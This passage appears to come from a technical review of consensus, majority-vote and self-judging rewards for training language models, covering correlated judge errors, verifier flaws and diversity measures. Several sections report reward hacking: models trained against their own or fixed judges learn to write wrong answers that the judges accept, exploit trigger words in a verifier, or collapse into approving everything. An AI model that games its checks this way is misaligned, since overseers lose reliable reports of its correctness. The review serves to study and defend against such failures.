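Wilson found that the pushes from wrong pseudo-labels were nearly unrelated. If B pushes each have length 1 and the average cosine between them is ρ, their sum has length √(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ)). For 256 unrelated pushes, the sum has length 16. Wilson measured an average cosine of 0.022 for true-answer gradients on questions where the majority answer was correct, which gives a length of 41 for the same number of pushes. The useful signal therefore grows faster than the errors as the batch gets larger.

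In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label hardly affects what the model learns about it. The question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. For 76 questions in one batch whose majority answer was wrong, Wilson estimated that the majority-vote update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

In Wilson's test with flipped labels, the common rule was based on length. It flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, which favours short responses on every question. These are the corrected cosines with the true-answer update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

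| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error explains the values above 1. Random flips at a rate ε multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% leaves 40% of it.

The main comparison excludes questions on which the sampled responses were all right or all wrong, because rewards based on the true answers produce no update for them. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 questions. Majority voting can still produce an update on such questions, for instance when the samples contain several different wrong answers. Including them left the corrected cosine at 0.985, but the part of the majority-vote update perpendicular to the true update grew from 43% to 75% of the true update's length. The hardest questions therefore add substantial noise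 in a batch of ordinary size.

Training with true answers outperformed majority-vote training mainly when accuracy was measured by a vote over many responses. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500 had risen by about 24 points with majority-vote training and 26 with true answers. The accuracy of a vote over 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true answers.

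### From scattered errors to a shared one

Ding's and Wilson's results are compatible, because both depend on whether errors point in the same direction. In Ding's simulations, the errors also cancel at the start, since as many wrong pseudo-labels favour + as favour −. Comparing gradients at that point would not reveal a problem. The model can still collapse because its next votes depend on its last update, so a small shared tilt can change many labels in the same direction. Errors cancelling in one batch therefore doesn't rule out a later collapse.

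Wilson found weak evidence that errors can accumulate. Errors from different training steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true-answer gradients. Over the nine steps Wilson measured, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The full runs lasted only 26 steps, which is too short to tell whether this leads to collapse.

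Longer runs suggest it might. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on MATH during prolonged majority-vote training, although its reward kept rising. The same model had a corrected cosine of 0.997 in Wilson's comparison. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics, stayed stable with majority voting.

The difference between one update and a long run may also explain why two findings about fixed pseudo-labels conflict. Wilson found that, at step 20, labels from the original model delivered only 63% of the useful part of the true-answer update, while labels from the current model delivered 98%. But Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels prevented collapse. The model learns less from fixed labels at each step, but those labels stay the same even if the model drifts.

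To follow shared errors through whole training runs, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic and deliberately introduced mistakes into an otherwise perfect verifier (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*). Moderate random errors only slowed learning. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to add the word, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model started writing code and inventing its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. This happened even though the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so the initial false-positive rate is a poor guide to the risk.

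A shared error does less harm if the model can't exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes faulty programming tests that inflated the reward without changing accuracy on new problems. But it also cites experiments in which wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. Errors specific to single questions are therefore less dangerous than shared ones, but they still lower accuracy.

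### The untested case of solvers and verifiers

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and the simulations allowed at most six possible answers per question. A mathematics problem can have any number as its answer, and a stock answer may start with almost no probability on most questions. Wilson used language models but did not follow any of them to collapse.

Neither studied solver-verifier training, where shared errors could be more common. A wrong majority answer, such as 30 instead of 12, is usually specific to one question, but a format check can reward the same superficial feature on thousands of questions, much like Wilson's flips by length. If it does, larger batches would not average the error away.

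The risk may be even greater when the model also acts as judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse" in which a model that verifies its own responses approves nearly all of them. Becoming more permissive raises the reward on every question, so it is a shared direction in Ding's sense. Sci-CoE's separate judge has fixed parameters, so training can't make it more permissive, but the model being trained can still write more permissive checks.

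Sci-CoE's unlabelled stage used 18,000 or 30,000 questions, far more than the 128 that were safe for majority voting in He and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has varied the number of questions in this stage widely, or measured whether the errors in Sci-CoE's verdict tables are biased in the same direction across questions.

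## Why adding more checkers may not help

Sci-CoE scores a solution by the share of checks it passes, so one check's mistake matters less when there are many checks. This works only if the checks make different mistakes. He and colleagues give the formula. If each of M checks is wrong with probability e, and the errors of any two checks have correlation ρ, the average verdict has variance

e(1 − e)/M × [1 + (M − 1)ρ].

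The variance measures how far chance moves the average. At ρ = 0 the checks err independently, and at ρ = 1 they always err together. For sixteen checks that are each wrong 30% of the time:

| Correlation | Variance | Equivalent number of independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 1 |

The last column is M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ). It approaches 1/ρ as M grows, so at a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand checks are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

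A low variance doesn't make the average right either. Suppose a third of solutions are so deceptive that each check misjudges them 80% of the time, but misjudges the rest only 5% of the time. The overall error rate is again 30%, and the correlation is about 0.6. A majority vote of sixteen checks gets nearly all the ordinary solutions right but more than 99% of the deceptive ones wrong, so its error rate is about 33%, slightly worse than a single check's. Averaging removes the errors that checks make separately but not the ones they share, much as gradient errors cancel across a batch only when they are unrelated.

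### Nine judges worth two

He et al. do not report ρ for Sci-CoE's checks, but others have measured it for language models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been correct about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors concern sentences on which people also disagree, but on a second task with clearer answers, the panel was again worth only about two independent votes.

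*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models pick the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model-prompt combinations to check labels for online shopping products.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
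| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The last column doesn't measure accuracy. The three large models in the third row were right 93.3% of the time by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven judges, equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, was right 91.5% of the time. A low correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on some pairs where a group of biased judges already supported the response that the new label marked as worse, which made the majority wrong on those pairs. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though more of its decisions were wrong.

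In Sci-CoE, a single model writes all the checks and a single judge applies them, so the correlation could be higher than in these panels. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference on only one of two datasets.

### Training a model to convince its judge

None of these judges had to grade a model trained to produce answers they would accept. Zhou (2026) tested this case in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K training question and judged them itself, without a reference answer. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy near 20% by turning off its step-by-step thinking and requiring a fixed reply format, so that many wrong answers were left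 for training to make more acceptable to the judge.

A hidden audit compared each final answer with the dataset's answer, and neither the judge nor the training process had access to the result. After self-play, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The change in the answers was enough to explain the rise, even without a more lenient judge. On a sample of 128 problems, the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. The later wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. In a control run that rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely moved.

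That gap has a simple upper limit. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts), and m the share of correct answers it rejects. Then

gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

At 20.9% accuracy the limit is 79.1 points, and the gap reached 73.5. In a run with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 84%, the limit was 16 points and the gap was 8.6. The limit has to hold for the model's current accuracy because no pass rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is more informative that the gap came so close to the limit when accuracy was low. The risk is greatest on questions the model usually gets wrong, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

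### The same effect with written solutions

Zhou's main experiment is unusual in suppressing the model's reasoning, but Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the same pattern with models that wrote out their solutions. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K against fixed judges. Under a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller model's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Under a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the larger model's answers rose from 66% to 78%, while accuracy stayed at 61%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but gave the smaller model no clear gain.

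Stronger judges in Wang's experiment were fooled less often, but the 7-billion-parameter judge still ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. In one example, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted this answer.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not reliably predict how well it will resist being fooled during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), some verifiers fine-tuned to classify answers were more accurate than ordinary models but easier to fool during training, even though they could see the reference answer.

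Judges without reference answers sometimes work, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose scores were adjusted using about a hundred labelled examples. Training against it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH-500 by 4.65 points, as much as training on the answer key, and the gap between reward and truth stayed stable. On 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed at first, training against the judge still helped, but less than training on the answer key. This fits the bound, since those problems leave the most room for error.

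### A panel from three model families

Zhou next gave the trained model's answers to judges that had not been used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted before and after self-play.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

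These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. In the run shown, Llama alone accepted 57% of wrong answers, and adding the other two judges lowered that by less than 2 points. The panel also accepted only 64% of correct answers, so its verdict was nearly useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

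Correlation between the judges explains only part of this. Multiplying their individual acceptance rates shows that three independent judges would together have accepted 24% before training and 47% after, while the panel accepted 44% and 55%. The panel was therefore much weaker than three independent judges from the start, but its acceptance rate rose mainly because each judge separately accepted the new answers more often. By Zhou's count, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if they were independent.

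Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and true accuracy did not change. It also produced errors that a fourth judge was more likely to accept. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Judges on a panel can also reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. Llama 3.1 8B then refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known before training, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges therefore did similar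 damage, with one model losing 85% of the former-state capitals it knew and the other losing 95%. When each model was instead rewarded for matching its own majority answer from before training, the loss was only about 10%.

### Why a stricter count doesn't remove the problem

Zhou proves a general result about panels. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each judge's verdict on a wrong answer depends on one shared quality, its plausibility, and no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as plausibility rises.
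- Among equally plausible wrong answers, the judges' verdicts are independent.
- The rule for combining verdicts is monotone, meaning that changing one verdict from reject to accept never makes the panel reject.

Under these assumptions, making a wrong answer more plausible can never reduce the panel's chance of accepting it. Each judge can be modelled as drawing a random threshold and accepting any answer whose plausibility exceeds it. Raising the plausibility can turn a judge's rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so a monotone rule can only move the panel towards acceptance.

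For instance, suppose each judge accepts an implausible wrong answer 20% of the time and a plausible one 90% of the time:

| Rule | Implausible wrong answer | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 97% |
| All three must accept | 1% | 73% |

A panel that looked excellent on the first kind of answer would fail on the second, which training moves the model towards. The argument applies to majority votes, unanimous votes and weighted votes with positive weights. It also applies to Sci-CoE's solver reward, because an extra acceptance always raises the share of checks passed.

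The theorem is limited because the panel's acceptance rate approaches 100% only where every judge's rate does. If sixteen of these judges all had to accept an answer, a plausible wrong answer would pass only 19% of the time. But a correct answer that each judge accepts 95% of the time would pass only 44% of the time.

The first assumption is also strong. A check that adds 5, 8 and 28 rejects an answer of 31, however plausible the rest of the solution looks. The theorem therefore applies better to judges that score an overall impression than to checks that recompute a result.

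### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge produce its own answer. When the judge was only told to solve the problem before scoring, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers written after self-play. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by an answer before comparing, and counted a solution as accepted only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the solution throughout.

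Those two rates come from the sample of 128 problems, which had about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one wrong answer. A larger test gave similar rates. The judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the model's answers, and the comparison accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

A judge whose answer doesn't depend on the candidate can accept a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on the same problems. Zhou's judge solved 93% of them, so the limit is 7%.

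Zhou attributes the improvement to commitment, but extra computation may explain part of it. The scoring judge could write at most 256 tokens. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge that solved problems independently could write up to 2,048 tokens and reason step by step. A comparison with equal token budgets would separate the two explanations.

Independent solving also prevented reward hacking when it was used as the training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat. In the Gemma experiment, ordinary self-judging inflated the pass rate in three of five runs, while independent solving prevented this in all three runs that used it.

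This reward is also a consensus reward, because it rewards agreement between the model's answer and the judge's, which serves as the pseudo-label. It worked here because the judge could reason and was right 93% of the time, while the model in training could not and was right about 20% of the time. Their mistakes had little in common. If both added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, the judge would accept the wrong answer because it matched its own. Such shared errors are more likely when a model judges its own best work.

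The method also fails when the judge can't solve the task. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write sixteen programs for each of 120 programming problems and let a judge choose among them. When the same model was the judge, committing to a solution first widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one from 59 to 64 points. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap narrowed from 38 to 23. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges starting from their own wrong answer may also penalise correct ones.

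Open-ended answers pose a further difficulty because they rarely match word for word. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a marking scheme or a set of runnable tests, but leaves this for future work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead uses a second model that tries to expose errors to the judge.

### When acceptance and errors grow together

In Zhou's experiments, acceptance rose while accuracy stayed flat. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accuracy will fall. Let p be the share of all responses that a verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is

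p(1 − q).

Both p and q can rise at once. If p goes from 0.5 to 0.9 while q goes from 0.3 to 0.7, correct responses fall from 35% to 27%. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the loss from errors making up a larger share of accepted responses, and the right side is the gain from accepting more responses.

Two pressures determine whether q grows. First, accepted errors earn the same reward as correct responses, so the more common they are, the more they contribute to each update. Second, correct responses share features with accepted errors. If the model learns to write tidy, confident solutions because correct ones tend to look that way, wrong solutions with those features may become more common too. This second pressure can also lower q, and can outweigh the first.

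In a simple simulation, the change in correctness depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. With 10% wrong, correctness kept rising. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 50%, it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. Before this training, the model had learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but passed the verifier, and 40% failed it. After 20 rounds, 99.4% of responses to test prompts passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct.

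Training records can't, in general, reveal whether the accepted responses are correct. Two tasks could have the same questions, responses and verdicts, even if every accepted response is correct in one task and half are wrong in the other. Training on verdicts alone would produce the same records for both, so no method that uses only those records could tell them apart. Adding more checkers would only add more verdicts, which wouldn't solve the problem unless someone also knew how the checkers err. With true labels for a quarter of the accepted responses, a corrected version of the training reached 95.2% correctness.

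The analysis assumes a fixed verifier, so it doesn't apply directly to Sci-CoE, where the checks change during training.

### Convincing errors and identical checks

Checks can show high agreement on wrong solutions because they have all become copies of the same format check, even if the solutions haven't changed. High agreement can also arise because wrong solutions have become more convincing, even if the checks stay fixed and differ from one another.

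In the drawing problem, suppose one check confirms that Peter's number follows from Randy's, another that Quincy's follows from Peter's, and a third that the total is larger than any one person's number. These checks are varied, and each could catch a real mistake, but all of them accept the wrong total of 31. Adding other kinds of checks helps only if one of them redoes the final addition. If the checkers were instead four copies of a format check, adding almost any check that responds to correctness would help.

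Both failures let wrong solutions pass, and each can make the other harder to correct. Once every solution passes the existing checks, Sci-CoE's consensus term can't reward a better check. When the checks are simple and repetitive, the solver can learn more kinds of wrong solutions.

The plots of clustered checks from He and colleagues don't show whether the solutions also became more convincing. To find out, researchers could apply the same varied set of checks to wrong solutions from successive stages of training and see whether a growing share passes.

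## What diversity measures detect and what they miss

People who train on consensus rewards often lack the true answers that would reveal reward hacking. Diversity measures need no labels, so they are an obvious way to watch for it. A measure's usefulness depends on whether it is applied to answers, checks or questions, and on the criterion for treating two of them as the same.

### How many answers is a model giving?

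Suppose 70% of a model's answers to a question are 12, and 10% each are 15, 30 and 45. The model gives four different answers, but mostly one. Ecologists have the same difficulty in describing a forest with four species of tree when most of the trees are oaks. They use effective numbers, also called Hill numbers. An effective number of 2 means that the mixture is as diverse as two equally common species. For shares p, the formula is

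D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where q sets how much weight the common answers get. At q = 0, D is simply the number of different answers. As q approaches 1, D approaches 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. At q = 2 it is the inverse Simpson number, 1/Σp², where Σp² is the chance that two random answers match. For very large q, only the most common answer counts.

| Measure | Shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Shares 0.5, 0.5 |
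|---|---|---|
| Number of different answers (q = 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Effective number from entropy (q = 1) | 2.56 | 2 |
| Inverse Simpson number (q = 2) | 1.92 | 2 |
| 1 / largest share (q = ∞) | 1.43 | 2 |

If the model moved from the first column to the second, the top two measures would fall and the bottom two would rise. The top row measures richness, or how many answers there are. Further down the table, the measures depend more on evenness, or how equally the model uses those answers.

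Richness also depends on sample size. Eight samples from the first column contain 2.7 different answers on average, and 64 samples nearly always contain all four. Comparing the richness of two checkpoints therefore requires the same number of samples from each.

With a majority-vote reward, a group's average reward equals the largest answer share, so the bottom row is 1 divided by the average reward and adds no information beyond it. As the average reward rises from 0.7 to 1, the effective number in that row must fall from 1.43 to 1, and the other three effective numbers also end at 1. The fall in answer diversity is therefore mostly the same change as the rise in reward, measured differently, so it can't help decide whether that rise is reward hacking.

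### Fewer words, more evenly used

Richness and evenness can also change in opposite directions in real training. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small English language model, for nine rounds on only its own text. This setup is simpler than consensus training because it has no reward. In samples of 13,000 words, the final model used 24% fewer different words than the original. Its inverse Simpson number still rose by a factor of about 1.9, because the most common words had become less dominant. In longer samples, "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%.

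The model had become much worse, with its perplexity on human text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, 3.8 times as high as before. Yet the inverse Simpson number indicated that diversity had improved. Distinct-2 and distinct-3, the shares of two-word and three-word sequences that are different from one another, barely changed, each moving by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

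Training on human text also reduced both the number of different words and the dominance of the most common one, but perplexity improved by 40%. The direction of these changes therefore doesn't show whether a model is getting better or worse. Their size is somewhat more informative. Across several settings, the change in the number of different words ranked a degraded text above a healthy one about 97% of the time. But the number of training rounds did so 91% of the time without any use of the text, so much of what the diversity measure detects is that training has changed the model.

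### Pass@k

Pass@k is also sensitive to variety, but computing it requires the true answers. In the earlier example of ten questions, where the majority answer is correct on six, sharpening raises pass@1 from 32% to 60% and cuts pass@16 from 99% to 60%.

The same narrowing occurs when every reward is correct. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems with true answers. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

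They explain this by how early pass@256 reaches its ceiling. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already within a hundred-trillionth of 1. Training usually samples about eight responses per question, so one correct response suggests that pass@256 has no room left to grow. Further updates on that question still concentrate the model's probability on its favourite solutions. (One success in eight can also be luck. If p is really 0.001, pass@256 is only 23%, so the argument is weaker for very hard questions.)

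Pass@256 is a net figure, so it can fall even when the model learns to solve new questions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. When they updated the model only on questions with no correct response among the eight samples, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's level.

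Guessing can also produce a high pass@k. On a test with four options per question, random guessing has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%. A high pass@k therefore means little unless pass@1 is well above the guessing rate.

### One answer, several methods

A model can keep giving the right answer even after it has lost all but one of its methods for reaching it. Measures based on final answers can't detect this loss, and measures based on wording can't distinguish a new method from a new phrasing of the same method.

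d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid both problems with a benchmark called ModeBench. Its problems have many correct solutions, and a program both checks each response and identifies which solution it contains. In a graph-colouring problem, two valid colourings count as different solutions. In an arithmetic puzzle, so do two different routes to the same number.

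Counting the different correct solutions in eight tries would mix diversity with accuracy, because a more accurate model gets more chances to show a rare solution. They therefore use the chance that two correct responses contain different solutions,

1 − Σ q²,

where q is each solution's share of the correct responses. Here are two invented models for a problem with two solutions:

| | Model A | Model B |
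|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are correct | 20% | 90% |
| Split between the two solutions | 50/50 | 95/5 |
| Pass@8 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Different correct solutions in eight tries | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Chance that two correct responses differ | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Model B comes out ahead on the third and fourth rows although it nearly always uses the same solution.

Training with true rewards lowered this chance in 14 of 15 comparisons for a 3-billion-parameter model. The untrained model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number was as low as 22.

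Large commercial models produce an even narrower range of solutions. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were correct on 99.1% of responses at the first three difficulty levels, and two correct responses differed 23% of the time. The most diverse model under 2 billion parameters got only 27% right, but its correct responses differed 57% of the time. More sampling hardly helps. In 512 attempts at each Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found on average between one and four of the several hundred solutions.

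He and colleagues' sharpening theorem doesn't predict this loss, because it leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses unchanged. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss to sampling, where a solution with an early lead reinforces itself, much like an answer that pulls ahead in a close vote. When they stored one correct example of each solution and kept training on all of them equally, accuracy and diversity both rose, so higher accuracy doesn't require losing diversity.

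None of these runs used a consensus reward, but the result matters for majority voting. If all the samples follow one line of reasoning, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct, but the answer counts would be the same as if they had reached it in different ways.

### Checks that differ only in wording

One way to measure the diversity of verification strategies is to sort the checks into kinds and compute the entropy, but the result depends almost entirely on who or what does the sorting. Suppose that out of sixteen checks, twelve concern the answer's format, two recompute a step, one works backwards from the result, and one tests whether the answer is positive. The entropy is 1.19 bits, which corresponds to an effective number of 2.3 kinds. If all sixteen checks are worded differently and each wording counts as its own kind, the entropy is 4 bits and the effective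 number is 16.

The Vendi score avoids fixed categories by using degrees of similarity. Friedman and Dieng proposed it in *The Vendi Score* (2022). For n texts, the steps are:

1. Turn each text into an embedding vector and compute the similarity of every pair, so that a text has similarity 1 with itself.
2. Put these values in an n × n matrix and divide it by n. Its eigenvalues are then non-negative and sum to 1, like probabilities.
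3. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues and convert it to an effective number.

For n texts, the score runs from 1 when they are all identical to n when they have nothing in common (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 1.75. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other values of q, so users can still choose between richness and evenness.

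Any diversity score based on embeddings of the checks, including the angular score in Sci-CoE's reward, depends on similarities that may not reflect which mistakes the checks catch. For example, "Is the answer in seconds?" and "Confirm that the result has the dimension of time" share few words but catch the same mistakes, while two checks that recompute different lines of a derivation may read almost alike and catch different ones.

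### What a verdict tells you

With the verdict table, we can ignore wording and look at what the checks do. The information a verdict carries about something is the average number of bits by which learning the verdict reduces our uncertainty about it.

The earlier format check accepted s1, s2 and s3 and rejected s4, although only s1 was correct. If each solution is equally likely to be under review, the uncertainty about which one it is starts at 2 bits. A rejection, which happens a quarter of the time, leaves no uncertainty. An acceptance leaves three candidates, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the verdict gives 0.81 bits of information about which solution the judge has seen.

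Uncertainty about correctness starts at 0.81 bits, because one solution in four is correct. After an acceptance, one of the three possible solutions is correct, so the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. A rejection again leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.69 bits, so the verdict provides only 0.12 bits of information about correctness.

| Checks | Bits about which solution | Bits about correctness |
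|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 0 |
| Format check, or four copies of it | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Perfectly accurate check, or four copies of it | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The four different checks together | 2.00 | 0.81 |

Only the first column is available without labels. It can be used to identify checks that accept everything and to tell the four different checks from four copies of one check. But the format check and the perfect check get the same score, because both separate one solution from the other three.

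The second column can also mislead. A check that accepted only the three wrong solutions would still carry 0.81 bits about correctness, because reversing its verdicts would identify the correct one. The four different checks give each row of this small table a different pattern of verdicts, so together they would carry the full 0.81 bits whichever row was correct. That information is useful only if the same pattern marks correct solutions on other questions. The false-positive rate and the share of correct solutions that a check rejects are easier to interpret, and together they would reveal a reversed check.

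### Questions a model sets for itself

When a model writes its own training questions, the questions can become homogeneous as well. In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues reward the question-setting copy of the model for questions on which the solver is split. If s is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the majority, the reward is

min(s, 1 − s) − λ × (share of the batch that resembles this question).

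The first term is highest, at 0.5, when five of ten answers agree, and is 0 when all ten agree. The second term penalises repetition. It uses BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, to group similar questions, and a question whose group makes up a quarter of the batch loses a quarter of λ.

The first term rewards the question-setter for questions that divide the solver, so the solver's answers to new questions stay varied even if it is getting worse. Answer entropy is therefore informative only when measured on a fixed set of questions. An ambiguous question with two readings can also split the solver evenly and earn the full reward from this term.

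The repetition penalty doesn't keep the questions varied for long. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured the diversity of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions and found that it fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The score then recovered, but only because the questions had become far longer, and longer questions contain more different word pairs. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues again attribute mainly to length. Their own method, R-Few, shows the question-setter up to five human-written examples each time, from a pool of 1% or 5% of a large dataset. Question diversity and length stayed stable with R-Few.

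### Two illusions of variety

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why R-Zero's penalty fails. First, it compares questions only within a batch, so the model can return to the same questions in the next round without penalty. Second, it compares wording, so it can miss questions that ask the same thing in different words. The paper's examples include three differently worded questions that all ask how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" have no two vowels side by side.

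During R-Zero's training, the share of questions that GPT-4o judged to duplicate an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%, even though the repetition penalty kept falling, which should have meant that the questions were becoming more varied. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests fell from 49.1% after three rounds of training to 42.9% after five, about where it had started.

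The duplicate shares of 71% and 84% are probably too high as absolute figures. GPT-4o was instructed to count doubtful cases as duplicates, along with any two questions that need the same core method. The pool of earlier questions also grows with every round, making a match more likely. But pool growth can't fully explain the figures, because under R-Diverse the share fell from 59% to 53% while its pool also grew.

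Li and colleagues compare questions by method: a model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral variable names, and they compare embeddings of the programs. The question-setter loses reward when a question is too similar to any earlier one or too close to the average of them all. The solver also practises on some old questions. With these changes, the mathematics average rose in every round and reached 52.6%. It reached 49.6% without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5% without the comparison by program.

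Repetition may not be the only reason for R-Zero's decline. As questions get harder, the majority answer is more often wrong, which would also hurt the solver. But R-Diverse's questions got harder too, and its solver kept improving.

### Counting topics

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorts questions by topic instead. An embedding model divides about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 clusters, and each new question goes to the nearest one. The effective numbers in this table follow from the entropies that Mishra reports:

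| Question-setter | Clusters in use | Effective number | Share of questions in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 31 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 13 | 79.5% |
| Prism (Mishra's method) | 107 | 56 | 42.4% |

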